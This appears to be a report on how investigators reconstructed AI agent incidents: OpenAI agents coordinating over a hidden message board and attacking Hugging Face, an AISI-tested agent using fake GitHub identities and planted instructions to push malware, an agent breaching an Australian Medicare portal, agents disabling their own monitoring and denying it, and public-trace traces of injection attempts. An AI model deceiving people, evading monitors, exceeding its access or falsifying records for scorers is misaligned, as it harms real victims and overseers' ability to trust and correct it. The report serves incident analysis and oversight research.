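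OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR's investigators found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two reports may be describing different logs, but neither makes this clear. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report when it published its own.

The copy of the board may also be inaccurate. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough control over the surrounding systems that they could probably have deleted or changed messages. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely, because the agents had little reason to make them and failed whenever METR saw them try to delete messages. But METR had no transcripts from 19 July to check this.

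### Investigating agents with agents

Both inquiries depended on analysis agents. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand "was impractical".

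METR's investigators had more transcripts than they could read, so they gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, often in large groups that managed further agents. OpenAI provided the computing credits, which the investigators estimate were worth about 400,000 dollars over the six days. The investigators ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches.

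The analysis agents also made mistakes that took some time to discover. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, while another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look like a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the attacking agent had received approval from other agents on the board.

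METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. A program that checks quotations, like the one in *EAIR*, wouldn't catch this.

GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an internal research model ran the rest. METR found no evidence that the analysis agents had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Using another developer's model for at least part of the work would have been a useful check. Models from different developers can make similar mistakes, but they are less likely to share a reason to protect the agents under investigation.

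Hugging Face's use of analysis agents was probably the safer one, because people could test many of the agents' answers, for example by trying a recovered password. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and decoding the attacker's traffic recovered the rest. It is much harder to test whether an agent joined an attack mainly to learn about its scorer.

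METR was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, and it expects some errors remain in its report. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes the analysis agents made, but that the inquiry would have been infeasible in six days without the agents.

### Why a readable board didn't lead to early detection

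People at OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
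| 5 July | Artifactory had failed after heavy use, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI replaced it, which cleared the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

METR studied a different message board from the one responders noticed in June. The earlier board disappeared when OpenAI replaced Artifactory on 6 July, and agents began to build new ones on 8 July. Some of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, so they may already have learned to look for such a channel.

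The agents' writing was readable, but this made little difference because nobody was assigned to read it. The alerts in the table came from the agents' effects on computer systems, not from anything they wrote. OpenAI monitored chains of thought, but mostly those of agents that helped its staff write code, not those in research tests. The messages were in the names of folders in a service for distributing software, where people would have had no reason to look. They also accumulated quickly, with 53 agents posting 1,188 messages in the first three hours of the main board, or about one every nine seconds.

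The June responders found the board, but OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of it or of the significance of the communication. The setting may have contributed, because in a test of hacking ability, an agent that scans a network can look as if it is doing its job, and a responder might not ask why it is writing to other agents.

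OpenAI says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company made this judgement after it knew what to look for, and METR's inquiry didn't cover it. The alert would also have helped only if staff had responded differently from how they did in June, when the people on call already had evidence of the board and let the test continue. OpenAI has therefore changed its rules so that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This change is probably as important as the monitoring.

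Hugging Face had a similar problem. Several of its security tools produced alerts during the attack, but noze reports that the company's systems ranked them too low for anyone to connect them in time.

### OpenAI's view of communication between agents

OpenAI says that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic" but can create risk. It trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. It believes that this taught some models that working with other agents helps, and that they then improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off. Typically, an agent left notes in a shared system for its own use or as a test, and another agent found them and realised that other agents were present. Training sometimes rewarded the collaboration that followed.

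OpenAI looked for this behaviour in one of the training runs behind the internal research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. Someone who only counted unauthorised messages would have missed the change. OpenAI plans to train agents to better resist messages from unverified channels, and to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate.

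This explanation fits the behaviour on the board, where agents accepted assignments from strangers and helped one another even when this put them at some disadvantage. But it is OpenAI's account of its own training, and the outside investigators couldn't test it because their agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose.

### Limits on the outside inquiry

The agreement covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators had no access to the internal research model, so they couldn't replay a decision with one message removed to see whether that message had affected it.

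OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its reluctance to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

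Critics said that three people with a few days and a narrow list of questions were not enough for an incident this large. Some refused to call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. But OpenAI did invite them back twice, and it handed over far more transcripts after they showed that the first set was incomplete. METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent.

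Despite the restrictions, the investigators had most of what they needed to describe how the agents organised themselves on the board. They had much less evidence to show why these models behaved as they did, or whether other models would do the same. An audit should rest on evidence that another person can check, but readers can't examine the full transcripts and have to trust the investigators' reading of them. For instance, one agent decided after some hesitation to give up its own chance of passing for the sake of an experiment. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear whether that agent went through with it, and the investigators no longer had access to the transcript when they wrote up the case.

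### An unsanctioned channel

The board is weak evidence of how well people could audit a system whose developers had planned its records. The lender in the loan example could store every message with its sender, recipient, time and case number. The agents on the board chose their own names, had to fit each message into a folder name, and sent files in hundreds or thousands of pieces. Investigators spent much of their effort recovering information that a planned log would have contained. Agents with more room for each message might also have written more clearly, but they would still have had little reason to explain what their readers already knew.

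A designed message log could be worse than the board in one respect, because agents might falsify it if they expect it to affect their score. These agents tried to falsify the tool records they thought a scorer would read, but left alone the reasoning they apparently thought the scorer would ignore. They may have written freely on the board because they thought the scorer would ignore that too. Researchers could test this by giving teams of agents impossible tasks and an official message channel, and telling only half of the teams that a scorer reads the channel.

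## What investigations of other agent incidents could and could not establish

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. AISI had also meant its agents to work alone, but this time one agent was responsible for most of the misconduct. Of the investigations into these incidents, this one is therefore the closest to an audit of a single agent.

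### One agent behind two names

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking ability, in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Over the following days they reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, and AISI had published its findings by 5 August.

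The reviewers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. At least one such action occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). AISI could calculate these rates only because its staff also checked the runs in which nothing seemed to have gone wrong. The total of 19 is less informative, since many of the actions were steps in one agent's sustained effort.

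Software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of that effort from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It proposed a change that looked like a bug fix but contained malicious code. It then emailed both project maintainers under invented names and planted an instruction meant for other people's coding agents. A suspicious user ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access, and someone publicly warned that the code was malware.

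The agent denied this. A second account then said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it for the independent verification. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent also replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming to have fixed a mistake. A maintainer refused the change.

AISI's records of the run show that one agent controlled both GitHub accounts that called the code safe, although readers would have seen what looked like two people agreeing. A summary of the agent's reasoning describes a plan to wait a few minutes so that the second comment wouldn't look coordinated. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents looked like one attacker from outside. In both cases, investigators needed the agents' transcripts to learn how many agents were involved.

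But one transcript wasn't always enough at AISI either. An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. The Record reports that agents in separate sessions shared credentials, and that one wrote rules for the others on how to avoid using up a shared request limit. Once several agents could act through the same account, the account name no longer showed which agent was responsible.

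A reviewer who opened only a later agent's transcript could have seen it read the instructions, but not why another agent had written them. AISI could look for the agent that wrote them because it had the other runs too. It also had to allow for false messages. During its long effort, the main agent left a fake automated notice for the next AI agent that its code change had been approved and was waiting to be merged. An agent that believed the notice might have given an honest but wrong reason for merging the code.

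### What the agent thought was real

AISI could explain part of the behaviour. The agents were trying to complete their assigned task, the task was hard, and nobody had told them not to use the internet against real people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counts five possible contributing factors in the technical report.

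Having many runs helped AISI weigh these factors. Some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty prompt can't explain all of the misconduct. An auditor with a single transcript containing both the faulty prompt and the misconduct couldn't have told whether a correct prompt would have prevented it.

The investigators couldn't determine when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI says its analysis presents "a mixed picture", and iTnews reports that the agent considered in its recorded reasoning whether its environment was real. This is evidence that the agent thought about the question, but its view could have changed during the run, and its recorded reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

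The agent's actions are ambiguous too. Timing a fake review makes sense if the maintainer is a real person, but it makes equal sense if the agent thinks it must fool a simulated one to pass. How worrying the incident is depends on whether the agent knew the person was real and was willing to harm them, or made the dangerous mistake of believing it was in an exercise. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

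Researchers could test this by repeating the challenge on a sealed copy of the internet and varying how clearly the agent is told that the people are real. If it deceived them just as often when told they were real, belief in a fictional test would be a poor explanation. The experiment would show the model's general tendencies, but not what this particular agent believed at the time.

AISI was investigating its own test, so it had unusually good access but also an interest in how the incident looked. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out the scope.

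### The Medicare breach

The government agency affected by an earlier incident had much less information to work with. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare portal.

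OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patients' records or other personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

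| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in an inbox for security tips from the public | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |

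The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. An organisation that kept its server logs for 60 days would have deleted the relevant ones more than three weeks before the email arrived.

OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions" of test and training runs. A person spending one second on each run would need about 139 working years to review one billion, so software must have done most of the selection. That makes it hard to know what else such a review missed. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other Australian government systems were potentially compromised.

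The public evidence about what happened is fairly good, but most of it comes from OpenAI. Services Australia confirmed the weakness, which supports OpenAI's account of how the agent got in but doesn't prove that the agent did nothing else once inside. To check that, investigators would need the agent's transcript and the server's logs. Identifying the agent also depends on OpenAI's records.

The agent needed spending data for its task and had failed to get some elsewhere, which suggests an obvious motive for attacking a government server. But the published account doesn't explain why it did so instead of reporting that the data weren't available.

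Australia's official review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, mostly addresses disclosure and the government's response. It found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but the company's later engagement constructive. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early.

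PM&C acknowledged that AI developers can see more of their models' behaviour than anyone else, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that in October OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal safeguards.

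A reporting deadline would inform victims sooner, but it wouldn't by itself give them the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes separate recommendations on what incident reports should include and on what developers and the organisations that use agents should keep for investigators who ask. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", so the agency had to rely on the company's cooperation for anything beyond the report.

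### When the developer can't explain its own agents

Good access to an AI system doesn't guarantee that investigators can explain its behavior. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened its internal safety monitoring. Both agents were working on coding tasks at the time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of them later denied weakening the monitoring. OpenAI knew what the agents had changed but said it lacked a satisfying explanation for why.

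Auditors can often learn from transcripts what prompted an agent to do something on a particular occasion. ABC News reports, for example, that these agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. But OpenAI also needs to know why its models would interpret routine instructions that way, and whether they would do it again. Those questions are about the models' general tendencies, and auditors can't answer them from a single run, however complete its record and however many agents took part.

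OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in trying to finish their work. Researchers could test this by giving agents similar tasks and varying whether the monitoring gets in the way. Agents that were merely persistent should weaken the monitoring mostly when it blocks them. If agents also weakened it when it didn't affect the task, OpenAI would have more reason to suspect them of avoiding oversight.

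The denial is a reason not to treat an agent's later answers as testimony. How to interpret it depends on what was in the agent's context when it answered. The agent may have had no way of knowing what it had done if the record of the change had dropped out of its context, but ignorance is a much less plausible explanation if the record was still there. An investigator who questions an agent therefore needs to save its full context along with its answer. The weakened monitoring is also a problem, because an absence of alerts is poor evidence of good behaviour while alerts are switched off.

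### What outsiders can learn from public traces

Some investigators start without any of the developer's records. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, has reconstructed agents' activity from traces they left on public websites. Its first investigation used urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses. Agents had been using the service to reach parts of the internet otherwise closed to them, and its public scan records preserved many of their requests.

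In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents. They are fairly confident about the activity from 6 March onwards. On that day, something tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics, first by requesting them directly, then through a service that converts web pages into text, and finally by packing a custom program into a web address. The evidence from November is weaker because those requests were simpler.

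The requests didn't reliably identify their sender, so Cable and colleagues looked for similarities with known activity. OpenAI had confirmed that some of its agents were behind a swarm on an abandoned German wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how thousands of agents had used the wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Much of the urlquery.net traffic consisted of requests for the same data the wiki agents were seeking, and it collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. Based on shared targets, tactics and timing, Cable and colleagues linked the swarm to two of the three attempted hacks they found, one on the data provider Data USA and the other on the Australian health institute that the Medicare agent had also targeted.

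The dates for the institute don't quite match. Information Age places the Medicare agent's failed attempt there before the breach early on 19 June, but Cable and colleagues date the attempts they found to 20 and 21 June. Time zones widen the gap, since 4am on 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in UTC, which Cable and colleagues used for their scan counts. Agents may have targeted the institute more than once, or one of the dates may be wrong. Public traces can't settle the matter, but OpenAI's transcripts probably could.

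A week later, the same team's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can sometimes work out an agent's task. The team used a Portuguese web archive that had recorded more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. Requests for data on victims of race-based bullying in four states in the 2017–18 school year appeared repeatedly. These details match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research, about which of the four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of such victims. More than 10,000 of the requests also contained a tag that began with "oai", which may stand for OpenAI, though anyone can add a tag.

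One request gave the state number as "1 OR 1=1". A normal request returns the records for state 1. Because "1=1" is always true, a badly protected database might treat the longer version as a request for every record. This was a basic hacking attempt, and it failed. In the 40 seconds before it, the agents had tried state numbers such as 0, −1 and 999. They may have been testing how the site handled invalid input, or guessing at its numbering. Cable and colleagues say they can't tell which without the agents' reasoning.

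In a similar case in Canada, the archive captured 899 requests to the national library related to divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of these carried attacks. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues were more cautious here and didn't confidently attribute the requests to the company.

Even when outsiders can name the operator, they can't tell from requests alone how many agents sent them. Two hundred thousand requests could come from one agent running a program in a loop, or from thousands of agents making a few requests each. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five investigations and marks two of them "Model and operator unknown". In one of these, an agent had tried to analyse a jazz recording for a test question by splitting a program across 42 web addresses. The agent's purpose is clear, but because its operator is unknown, investigators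 have nobody to ask for the transcript.

The public records are also incomplete. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the three hacking attempts in their first investigation succeeded, but they couldn't rule out success through private scans or other routes. They published on the day the Prime Minister announced the Medicare portal breach, but the portal wasn't among the three targets they investigated. Outsiders found a failed attack on one Australian agency, but OpenAI's own records revealed the successful attack on another.

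### An ordinary business failure

In all these incidents, agents did something their developers hadn't approved. For a company that uses agents in its daily work, a more typical failure may be the one Guda and colleagues describe, where an out-of-date policy document led to unneeded identity checks at the lender.

According to the builders, internal auditors there could answer all three questions. The agents had followed the rules they were given, so the auditors didn't need to interpret any agent's motives. The case is encouraging for auditors of multi-agent systems, but the incident's cause was unusually simple.

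### Comparing the incidents

The table sets these cases beside the Hugging Face attack.

| Case | Main evidence | What happened? | Which part did it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI test | Records of all 122 runs | Well established | Well established for the main sequence | Partly known, but not when the agent knew its actions were real |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI's records and the agency's own checks | Mostly established, on OpenAI's account | One internal agent, according to OpenAI | Task known, decision to attack unexplained |
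| OpenAI's weakened monitoring | OpenAI's internal records | Established by OpenAI | Established by OpenAI | No satisfying explanation |
| Transluce's investigations | Public scans and web archives | Individual requests known | Operator sometimes known, number of agents unclear | Likely task sometimes known |
| Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts and a message board | Mostly established | Many roles traced | Main motives identified, with some doubt |
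| Lender's identity checks | Tool calls linked by case number | Established | Established | Out-of-date policy document |

Investigators with transcripts generally established more than those without, whether they were studying one agent or hundreds. But comparing these cases can't isolate the effect of the number of agents, because the cases also differ in models, tasks and the investigators' access. AISI's staff had 122 runs of their own test to review, while METR's team had six days at another organisation's offices and more than ten times as many transcripts. If AISI's account is clearer, the smaller amount of material could be enough to explain why.

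Published incidents are also few, and many are ones that companies chose to disclose. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident instead, and disclosed it publicly the next day. How the company classified an event therefore partly determined what the public learned and how soon. Outsiders can only partly correct for this. Axios reports that volunteers kept finding undocumented sites used by rogue agents.

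The way incidents are detected also biases the public record towards those that left evidence outside the agents' own records. This probably makes it look easier to establish what happened than it typically is. AISI noticed its incident because an agent used Tor, and it is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. An agent that misled a colleague inside a company's own system might never trigger a network alert or appear in a public archive.
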